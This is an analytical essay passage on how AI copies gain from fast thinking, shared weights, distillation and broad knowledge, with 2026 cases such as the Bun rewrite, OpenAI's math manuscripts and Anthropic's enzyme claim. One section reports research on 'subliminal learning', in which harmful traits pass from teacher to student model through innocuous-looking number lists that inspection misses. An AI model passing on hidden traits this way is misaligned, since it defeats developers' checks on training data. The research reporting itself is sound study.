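In the 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This figure is part of his definition of a future system, not a measurement of an existing one. He adds that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for the AI to use its full speed. His numbers vary within the essay. He later writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, then imagines a country of AIs that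 takes ten mental actions for each human one.

Dean forecasts 300,000 AI copies running at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 running at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year, using 6% of the leading company's computing power. In his summary, he gives higher figures, about a million copies and 500 words a second, which he calls 50 times human thinking speed. But 430 tokens a second would already be about 50 times as fast as Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute.

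The forecast depends on a new kind of chip and on a model that shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming much more capable. Dean says this part of his work relies heavily on the scenario's rapid progress. The figure of 50 times is a ratio of token speeds. If models still needed as many tokens as GPT-5 does for an hour's work, 430 tokens a second would give a speed multiplier between 1.5 and 15. Models that reached the same answers with fewer tokens would come closer to 50.

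### What faster thinking does for a whole project

Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster thinking just as it limits the gain from extra workers. If 90% of a project is thinking and that part runs 50 times faster, the other 10% still takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9/50, or 11.8%, of its former time, so it runs about 8.5 times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 50 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
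|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 8.5 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 34 times | 100 times |

When half the project is something other than thinking, going from 10 to 50 times hardly helps.

Translating a program from one programming language to another should be near the bottom of the table, since almost all the work takes place on a computer. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a tool for building and running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. *The Rustification of Bun* reports that the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at public prices. It also quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand. That would make the AI version 33 times faster, but no team tried it, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

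Faster thinking may have had little to do with the speed of Bun's Rust rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that four groups of 16 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines in about two days, with two critical reviews of every change. Each copy averaged about three lines a minute. The translated code did not compile, and Claude spent roughly another 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

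Four engineers working 1,800 hours each would put in 7,200 hours in a year, while 64 copies running non-stop for 11 days would put in nearly 17,000. The copies probably did not all run the whole time, but the comparison shows that the job could have finished 33 times sooner even if no copy worked faster than an engineer.

Translating the code and fixing those errors took about two and a half of the 11 days, so doing both instantly would have shortened the job by less than a quarter. So much of the work could be automated because Bun's existing tests could check the translated code. Even so, Sumner said he monitored the process by hand for most of the 11 days (quoted in Willison, 2026).

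Getting the new version to users took longer than writing it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used it since 17 June, but Willison found on 19 July that Bun's latest regular release was still the one from 12 May. Prisma, a company that runs Bun, says people still had to audit and rework parts of the code after the team adopted it.

Thinking faster speeds up experiments on living things much less. A study might need three months of planning, a year of following mice as they age, and three months of analysis. Thinking 50 times faster would cut the six months of planning and analysis to less than four days. But the mice would age no faster, so the study would still take just over a year, making it only about 1.5 times faster overall. A fast thinker might also design a better study, or work out from existing data that nobody needs to run it.

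The same limit applies to building computers. Sotala describes a "speed explosion", in which AIs design faster hardware, run on it, and then design the next generation sooner. This continues until something else limits it, such as manufacturing time. If design and manufacturing each took a year, instant design would cut the cycle from two years to one, and only faster manufacturing could shorten it further.

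## Sharing learned skills between copies

A copy that thinks quickly still wastes time if it has to work out something another copy already knows. People waste far more time this way, because someone who has mastered a craft can't transfer the skill directly. A learner has to watch, ask questions and practise, often for years, and may still end up less skilled than the teacher.

### How human groups keep or lose a skill

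The anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of this process. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount *α*. Learners also differ from one another by an amount that depends on *β*, so a lucky few do better than the person they copied. If their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, the group's average skill changes in each generation by

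$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

The first term is the loss from poor copying. The second is the gain from having many learners who vary, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional for the next generation to copy. The constant 0.577 comes from the shape of the Gumbel curve. Skill improves only if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires a group larger than

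$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

| α/β (higher means harder to pass on) | Learners needed to avoid losing skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians had a much simpler toolkit than people in mainland Australia. Rising seas cut Tasmania off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools disappeared from the Tasmanian record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich estimates that the island had 800 to 1,000 learners. By his formula, a group of that size can sustain skills with a ratio of up to about 7.4, while 4,000 learners could sustain 8.9.

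Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. They point to studies of small societies in which people learn mostly from their parents rather than from the best practitioner. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easier to make than the woven baskets and seaworthy canoes that Tasmanians kept making. Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and six of those showed no effect of population size.

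*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, argues that people learn from their parents first and later copy anyone who is clearly better. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of Henrich's equation is multiplied by *p*. Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same unless *p* is zero. The reply adds that a census may not show how many people exchange knowledge, and that some of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data. It defends the mechanism well but does less to support the Tasmanian example, which it leaves for a separate paper.

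Experiments give the idea some support. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) defends an experiment in which people played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple tool, an arrowhead, and a complex one, a fishing net, which earned more but was easier to get wrong. Larger groups were more likely to keep the ability to make nets. Derex estimated that a lone player would have had an 80% chance of ending up making only arrowheads. If players acted independently, nobody would still be making nets in 64% of pairs (0.8<sup>2</sup>), compared with only 3% of groups of 16 (0.8<sup>16</sup>).

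Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex replied that individuals in larger groups were more likely to make nets, though the difference was not statistically significant. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Martens*, found that larger populations did no better in their own experiment, but they did not conclude that size never helps. A large group may therefore protect a skill mainly because someone in it is likely to keep practising it.

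Copying weights removes *α*, and with it the threshold, since even a single copy can preserve a skill perfectly. But if learners reproduce a skill exactly, *β* is also zero, and the formula gives no improvement. An AI developer can avoid this by letting copies try different things while they work and then copying the best result exactly. Having many copies still helps little if they all try the same thing. Going from a thousand learners to a million adds 6.9*β* to the gain, so it adds nothing when *β* is zero.

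A developer who has saved a model's earlier weights can also restore a lost skill by loading a file. By contrast, Henrich and colleagues describe a Tongan weaving technique that disappeared after European contact and that people began to reconstruct from a tattered museum specimen.

### Written instructions and shared memory

The simplest way for one copy to teach another is to write instructions. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a format for this called Agent Skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and, if needed, programs to run. The model starts with only the name and a short description of each skill, and reads the rest when it's relevant to a task. People can read and correct the instructions, and other models can use them too.

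Even a long instruction file of 8,000 tokens takes up only about 30 kilobytes, and a copy can read it in about a second. But the copy has to read it again in every new conversation, and it learns only what the writer managed to put into words. For many skills, that is a small part of what an expert knows.

Copies can build up a much larger shared memory by adding notes as they work. Reading all the notes makes the input long, which slows down the hardware. Copies can instead search the notes and read only the relevant ones, but then they may miss something they didn't know to look for.

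A model can also lose useful information when it shortens its notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that repeatedly rewrote its own notes on how to do a set of tasks. At one point the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the model got 66.7% of tasks right. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having the model add and edit separate entries instead of rewriting everything. Henrich's *α* describes this kind of copying loss, which occurred here even though a computer can copy text perfectly.

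A copy can also load the intermediate results of another copy with identical weights and continue exactly where that copy stopped, with the whole conversation and all the reasoning so far available. No person can hand over a half-finished train of thought so completely. However, the handover includes only that one conversation, and there is no simple way to merge the intermediate results of two copies that have worked separately.

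### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This changes the student's weights, so the student doesn't have to reread the lesson as it would with notes.

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a model that classifies a picture as a dog. The model might assign a probability of 0.9 to "dog", 0.06 to "wolf", 0.02 to "fox" and 0.0001 to "cat". An ordinary label would tell the student only that the picture shows a dog. The teacher's probabilities also tell it that a wolf is 600 times more likely than a cat. If the teacher gives answer *i* a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the student gives it *q<sub>i</sub>*, training reduces the cross-entropy

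$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

One student model can learn from several teacher models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used distillation to compress a group of models into one that needed less computation to run, building on earlier work by Caruana and his collaborators. The models in the group can have different designs because the student learns only from their outputs.

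A student model trained on a teacher's predictions may miss some of what the teacher has learned. *Decentralized Learning with Multi-Headed Distillation* (2022) describes these predictions as incomplete information about the teacher's weights. One can measure this information by how much the predictions reduce uncertainty about the weights. Well-chosen examples reveal more, and the student may never learn a skill that none of the examples requires.

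Distillation also takes more computing than writing notes. Training a model on a token takes three times as much computing as generating one. If the teacher and student are the same size, generating a lesson and training on it takes four times as much computing as generating the lesson alone.

### Combining what copies learned separately

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks that digital minds have a much better method than distillation. In the abstract of a talk at MIT, Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, compares distillation to human education, which he calls slow and painful. Brains have to teach this way because each one is wired differently, and a list of one brain's connection strengths would be useless to another. Identical copies of a neural network can study different data and then average the changes to their weights. If *K*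 copies start from weights *w* and copy *k* changes its own by *Δ<sub>k</sub>*, they all continue from

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

Geoffrey Hinton says in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. A person would need about 3,200 years to communicate that much at the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, while a 10-gigabit connection would take less than two minutes. The abstract of Hinton's lecture, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, puts the advantage at a factor of millions.

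The copies learn less from each other than these figures suggest. Suppose a copy has studied a million tokens of new text. At about one bit per character, the text contains roughly 4 million bits of information. The change in the weights depends only on that text and on weights the other copies already have, so it can't contain more new information than the text does, even if it takes a trillion bits to send. Sending the text would take far fewer bits. But sending the weight change saves the other copies the work of learning, which can be considerable for a large amount of text or a skill that took many attempts to learn.

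Averaging also dilutes what only a few copies learned. If one copy in a thousand practises a task, the average keeps only a thousandth of the resulting change to its weights, unless other copies' weights changed in the same direction. This matters less in ordinary training, because the copies combine their changes after every small step and repeat the process many thousands of times. Hinton's argument describes this kind of training well and helps explain how models can absorb so much human text, but it applies less well to copies that have spent months in different jobs.

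The copies must also start from the same weights. A very small network shows why. It has two weights and computes

$$f(x) = \max(0, w_1x) + \max(0, w_2x)$$

Averaging the weights of two networks can destroy a skill they share if they store it in different places. Suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by each of two weights, replaces any negative result with 0, and adds the two results. With weights of 1 and −1, it returns the size of *x* without its sign, so both 3 and −3 give 3. With weights of −1 and 1, it does the same. But the average of the two sets of weights is 0 and 0, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. Copies that start out identical are much less likely to have this problem, though it can still arise if they train apart for too long.

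Copies of a model can train separately for some time before sharing what they have learned. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) trained language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less often than in standard training, and the results were as good. But all eight groups were learning to predict the same general kind of text, so copies that learned law, plumbing and chess separately would be a harder test.

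### Updating every copy

Once a developer has weights that include a new skill, every copy can have the whole skill, whereas each human surgeon has to learn an operation individually. Sending the weights of Kimi K2.6 to another machine takes about seven minutes. If every machine that has the weights keeps sending them to new machines, one at a time, 1,024 machines can have them in a little over an hour.

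The new weights are copied without loss. Copies in the middle of a conversation have to reread it, because their intermediate results came from the old weights. Most of the work is in training and checking the new version before it is shared. A careful check is worth the delay, since a fault in the new weights also reaches every copy within the hour.

### Why copies rarely learn on the job

Fast updates help little if copies have few new skills to share. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so a copy that finds a better way to do something loses it when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it in notes or trains on a record of the work later. With continual learning, a model's improvements from experience would last without either step.

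If developers train a model's weights a little after every job, the new training tends to overwrite old skills. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. With weights of 1 and 0, it correctly answers 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0. It now has to learn to answer 0 when both inputs are 1. Training lowers both weights equally until the new answer is right, at 0.5 and −0.5, but the answer to the old question is then 0.5 instead of 1. Weights of 1 and −1 would have answered both questions correctly, and training on both questions together would have found them.

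Large models have more room for new knowledge, but learning it still makes them forget some of what they knew. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general questions. Training all the weights reduced its score by 89%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, reduced it by 71%. Their method stores knowledge in a large number of memory slots and changes only the slots most specific to the new facts. With this method, the model learned as many of the facts as with the other two, and its score fell by only 11%. However, a fact is much easier to store than skill at a job, and losing 11% after every lesson would soon add up.

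Practising old material along with the new reduces forgetting, but it takes more computing and requires the developer to keep the old data. Researchers have not settled on a standard solution. About three-quarters of the human-written papers in the alphaXiv comparison claimed to beat the strongest existing method, which suggests that the field is making progress but hasn't solved the problem.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that AI's inability to learn on the job as people do is the main obstacle to its doing most office work. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, and found them mediocre at tasks such as choosing clips. A human assistant might also start out mediocre but would learn from mistakes and from Patel's preferences. He compared working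 with the models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom leaves after the first mistake. The next student gets written notes on what went wrong, but no notes would be good enough for a student to play well on the first attempt. Patel thought it about as likely as not that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do.

Dario Amodei disagreed on Patel's podcast in February 2026, saying that continual learning might not be a barrier, because a model with broad enough training and room for very long inputs may not need to learn much on the job. A million tokens of input is several days' reading for a person. Developers also release new models every few months and can train them on records of what earlier models did, which is a slow way to learn from experience but passes the learning on to every copy.

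Some of the work that agents did in 2026 supports Amodei's view. The copies of Claude that translated Bun and the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations didn't need to learn anything lasting from the job. But both groups could check their results unusually well, the first with Bun's existing tests and the second with mathematical proof. Patel's example is closer to ordinary office work, where the standard is what a particular employer wants and nobody has written it all down. Long inputs can help with that, but they don't replace practice, which the saxophone students would still need.

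Patel also expects a fast start once someone solves the problem. Copies could take jobs throughout the economy and combine what they learn, so that a single model gains experience of nearly every occupation at once. Together, the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform work 30,000 hours every hour, which would take a person working 1,800 hours a year almost 17 years. If all of that experience went into the weights, each copy would gain up to 17 years of practice every hour. The true gain would be much smaller, because the agents often do similar things and averaging loses some of what they learn, but even a small fraction of that rate would be far beyond anything in human education.

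### Passing on unwanted traits

People pass on useless habits along with useful ones. Children, for example, will copy a pointless tap on a box. Copies of a model can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

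Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher model to write insecure code, which also makes a model more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then had the teacher generate lists of numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers.

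The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. This suggests that it depends on the models having similar weights, rather than on a hidden message in the lists that any reader could decode. Training a student to imitate a teacher with nearly the same weights moves the student's weights towards the teacher's in general, including those that produce the unwanted trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically. If the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student further from the teacher.

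Hinton's averaging also depends on copies that start from the same weights. A developer could use a teacher from a different family of models, but could then no longer combine weights directly. Because the lists of numbers looked harmless, the developer cannot rely on inspecting the lessons and also has to test the student, which requires knowing which traits to test for.

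## Expertise across all recorded knowledge

A language model gets most of its skills from text that people wrote, and every copy of the model has some knowledge of nearly every subject in that text. People also inherit a large stock of knowledge, which is much of what separates them from chimpanzees, but nobody lives long enough to learn more than a small part of it, so they have to divide it among themselves.

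### Lifetimes of reading

An adult typically reads English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. Someone who kept that up for 16 hours a day, every day for 80 years, would read

$$238 \times 60 \times 16 \times 365 \times 80 \approx 6.7\ \text{billion words}$$

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or 27 trillion words. Reading that much would take a person about 4,000 lifetimes, or about 1,800 at the fastest reading speed that Zheng and Meister list.

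A model trained on that much text doesn't know thousands of times as much as a well-read person. Training sets contain many near-copies of the same text, along with computer code and text from other models, and they leave out much that is private or exists only on paper. The text is also too large to fit in the weights. Thirty-six trillion tokens come to about 135 trillion characters, and even perfect compression, at roughly one bit per character, would leave 17 terabytes, which is 34 times the size of Kimi K2.6's weights. A model of that size can keep the main content of many fields, but it has to lose most of the detail, probably starting with whatever only a few texts mention.

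### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Jones (2008) suggests why human experts have become so narrow. Inventors start life knowing nothing and have to reach the frontier of a field before they can add to it. Each advance moves that frontier further away, so the next generation can either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower part of the field and rely on other people for the rest.

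The microprocessor is one of Jones's examples. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to a history Jones quotes, probably only one person in the world did, an engineer named Federico Faggin.

Jones looked for signs of this burden in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999.

| Measure | Period | Trend |
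|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | 1975 to 1999 | Up from 1.73 to 2.33 |
| Age at first patent | After 1985 | Up by 0.66 years a decade |
| Chance that a solo inventor's next patent is in a different field | 1975 to 1993 | Down by about 6% a decade |

The rise in age is the least certain of these trends, because Jones could find birth dates for only about 56,000 inventors, who were not a random sample. Teams might also have grown for other reasons, such as changes in how companies organise research or share credit. But team size rose in all 36 technology categories he checked, and teams were larger where an invention built on more earlier patents. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

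Age did not follow the same pattern. In 31 of the 36 categories, inventors typically got their first patent at 29, however much there was to learn. Jones explains this with a model in which the cost of an education is

$$E = (bD)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here *D* is the depth of knowledge in a field, *b* is how broadly a person learns it, and *ε* is a positive number. People choose fields until expected income is equal across them, and they are then willing to take on the same total education in each. The product *bD* is therefore the same in every field, so in a field twice as deep, each person covers half the breadth. A person's rate of new ideas is proportional to *b<sup>β</sup>*, where *β* is also positive. If *β* were 0.5, for example, halving a person's breadth would cut that rate by 29%, other things being equal.

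Every copy of an AI model can know both chemistry and law, although training a model to know more takes longer and costs more. The model also has to reach the frontier of each field, because one that knew only a little about everything would not help Hoff and Mazor.

### What one mind could do with many specialities

Some discoveries join findings from two fields whose experts rarely read each other's work. The US patent system that Jones used divides technology into 414 classes, which form 85,491 pairs. An inventor who has mastered as many as five classes can look for connections within ten of those pairs. A model with expert knowledge of every class could look for them in all the pairs.

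Broad knowledge also reduces the need for explanation. A team of ten specialists has 45 pairs of people who may need to explain something to each other, and each specialist may not know what the others would find important. A single copy of an AI model can use its knowledge of all ten subjects while it works through one input. This advantage shrinks on jobs too big for one copy, because the copies then have to message each other about what they have done.

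The third benefit appears in long plans. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each in a different field, and fails if any step fails. A specialist who succeeds 99% of the time in one field and 50% of the time in the other nine will complete the plan about once in 500 attempts. An AI that succeeds 90% of the time in every field will complete it 35% of the time. Ten specialists who each do the step they know best will complete it 90% of the time. By this reckoning, an AI with broad but imperfect skills helps people who could never assemble such a team much more than it helps an organisation that already has one.

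### Expert-level answers

On written tests, leading models already outperform specialists in some fields. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Human experts correctly answered 21.1% of the 107 questions that don't require images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam's developer places the model among the highest scorers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting.

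Original research is a harder test than answering questions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results, and according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's results range from combinatorics and group theory to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, coding theory, cryptography based on lattices, and quantum complexity. Few mathematicians would attempt research in all six areas.

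People can also use an AI's broad expertise in fields where they have none. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on whether AI has sped up discovery, gives several examples. Anthropic engineers with no formal training in security asked Claude Mythos Preview to find software vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. Jarred Sumner, who translated Bun and is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic published a result from the attempt. METR cautions that simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

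### So much knowledge and so few discoveries

Until recently, these models seemed to do very little with the knowledge they contained. The Marginal Revolution post *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reproduces a question Patel had put to a scientist, which was why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice when two things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog, had joked in 2023 that the models had probably made discoveries and nobody had asked for them, but by 2025 he was less sure.

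The essayist Gwern proposed an answer in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). A model does not learn from its work, and Gwern knows of no one unable to form new memories who has produced a major new idea. A model also thinks only when someone prompts it, whereas people's minds wander when they are not concentrating, and a good idea may come to them during a break.

Gwern suggests imitating human insight with a program that picks two stored facts at random and has a model look for a connection between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program stores the best results so that it can pair them with other facts later. Gwern admits to not knowing how human insight works and offers this as one mechanism that is not obviously wrong. Most pairs would lead nowhere, so the search would be expensive. Gwern roughly estimates that it would cost at most 20 times as much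 as ordinary use.

Searching a million facts for good ideas two at a time would mean checking 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair, that would take 500 trillion tokens, or 26 days of GPT-5's total output at the rate Epoch AI estimated for October 2025. An AI company could afford that. But suppose one pair in a million contains a good idea, and the second model approves every good idea and 1% of the worthless ones. It would then approve 500,000 good ideas and 5 billion bad ones, so a person would have to review about 10,000 ideas for each good one. In medicine, finding out whether an idea is good can take a clinical trial.

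By August 2026, discoveries had become common enough for METR to look for changes in their rate. It found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities since January, compared with six in all of 2025, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. But serious vulnerabilities increased less than minor ones, and the number that attackers were known to exploit grew much more slowly.

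Mathematics had accelerated somewhat. AI had helped with three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, but METR considers this weak evidence because such lists are short. METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, although companies may be keeping their best improvements secret.

The same models know about all three areas, so broad knowledge alone can't explain why progress differs so much from one area to another. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain it either, since anyone can check whether an algorithm is faster by timing it. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, or that developers trained models more heavily on some kinds of problems than on others.

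### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. They were written by the unreleased model that had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt.

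If each group started from one problem, about 9% of the problems led to something that OpenAI thought worth publishing. The three hours cover only the successes. If the failures took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for each group it published, which is still very little for a research result. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes some exceptions to the standard procedure, including a result about the Riemann zeta function, which people also edited for readability.

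International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed results in distant fields, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard certain problems are for computers, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that dates from the 1940s. A mathematician who obtained either result would normally have spent years in that field. If the proofs are right, they are good evidence that one model can work in many specialities. They are weaker evidence that the model combines specialities, because 372 separate experts could have produced the same kind of collection.

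The results also partly answer Patel. The model did not need to daydream or learn on the job, which counts against Gwern's explanation, at least in mathematics. The discoveries came when somebody asked for them 4,000 times, which fits Cowen's joke rather well. But Patel expected a model to notice a connection that nobody had asked about. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model chose some of the problems itself, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

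It is still uncertain how many of the proofs are correct. By late November, about 42% of the main results had versions in Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two needed. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

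Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than OpenAI's earlier ones did.

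Even a Lean proof needs an expert to interpret it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge studied OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. OpenAI has since claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists decide what to do with it.

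The burden of knowledge has partly moved from the people who make discoveries to the people who check them. One model can write papers in dozens of fields in a few hours each, but a proof that hasn't been formalized in Lean has to be checked by an expert in its field, and each expert took decades to train. Errors are also hard to spot from the style, because a model produces a likely next token whether or not it has the relevant fact, so it can write a wrong step as fluently as a right one.

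### The enzyme dispute

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Anthropic's September announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), describes an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing. The company said Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

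According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates, which Anthropic narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme.

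Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. The agents worked for up to 20,000 hours in total, about 11 years of one person's working time, so they were fast because there were many of them. Still, each agent had to know enough biology to recognise that the pattern was odd.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively in that research. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the university said his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denies training on users' transcripts.

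If Anthropic is right that the other group's work wasn't in the training data, Claude's agents took a day to independently reach a finding that group had already made. Independent discoveries like this are common. If the work was in the data, the agents may have recognised the pattern instead of discovering it. Outsiders can't tell which happened without access to the data. The same problem arises with any model trained on so many sources, because even its developer may struggle to show that an idea is new to it.

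Nobody knows yet what the enzyme system does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who was not involved, called the results very interesting but preliminary and said they do not demonstrate gene editing. The gene-editing pioneer Feng Zhang found the work "genuinely intriguing". Claude can propose functions by comparing the system with everything biologists have published, but if the answer hasn't been published, somebody has to run experiments. Anthropic has built its own laboratory to run them.

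### Skill that nobody has written down

Some expertise has never been written down. An experienced biologist can often tell by looking whether cells are healthy, but may find it hard to explain how. Hong and colleagues tested how much AI models could help beginners with this kind of work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

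Although the models gave expert-level answers, they did not make the beginners competent laboratory workers. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%).

The models may still have helped, despite this result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

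Unwritten skill explains some of this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. But the researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult for this reason, and far more people managed it than they predicted, including those without AI.

Wrong answers were another obstacle. The models often made mistakes in analysing data on one task, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners knew too little to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. An expert can discard the same answer. The core sequence required success at every stage, so good advice on one task could not make up for bad advice on another.

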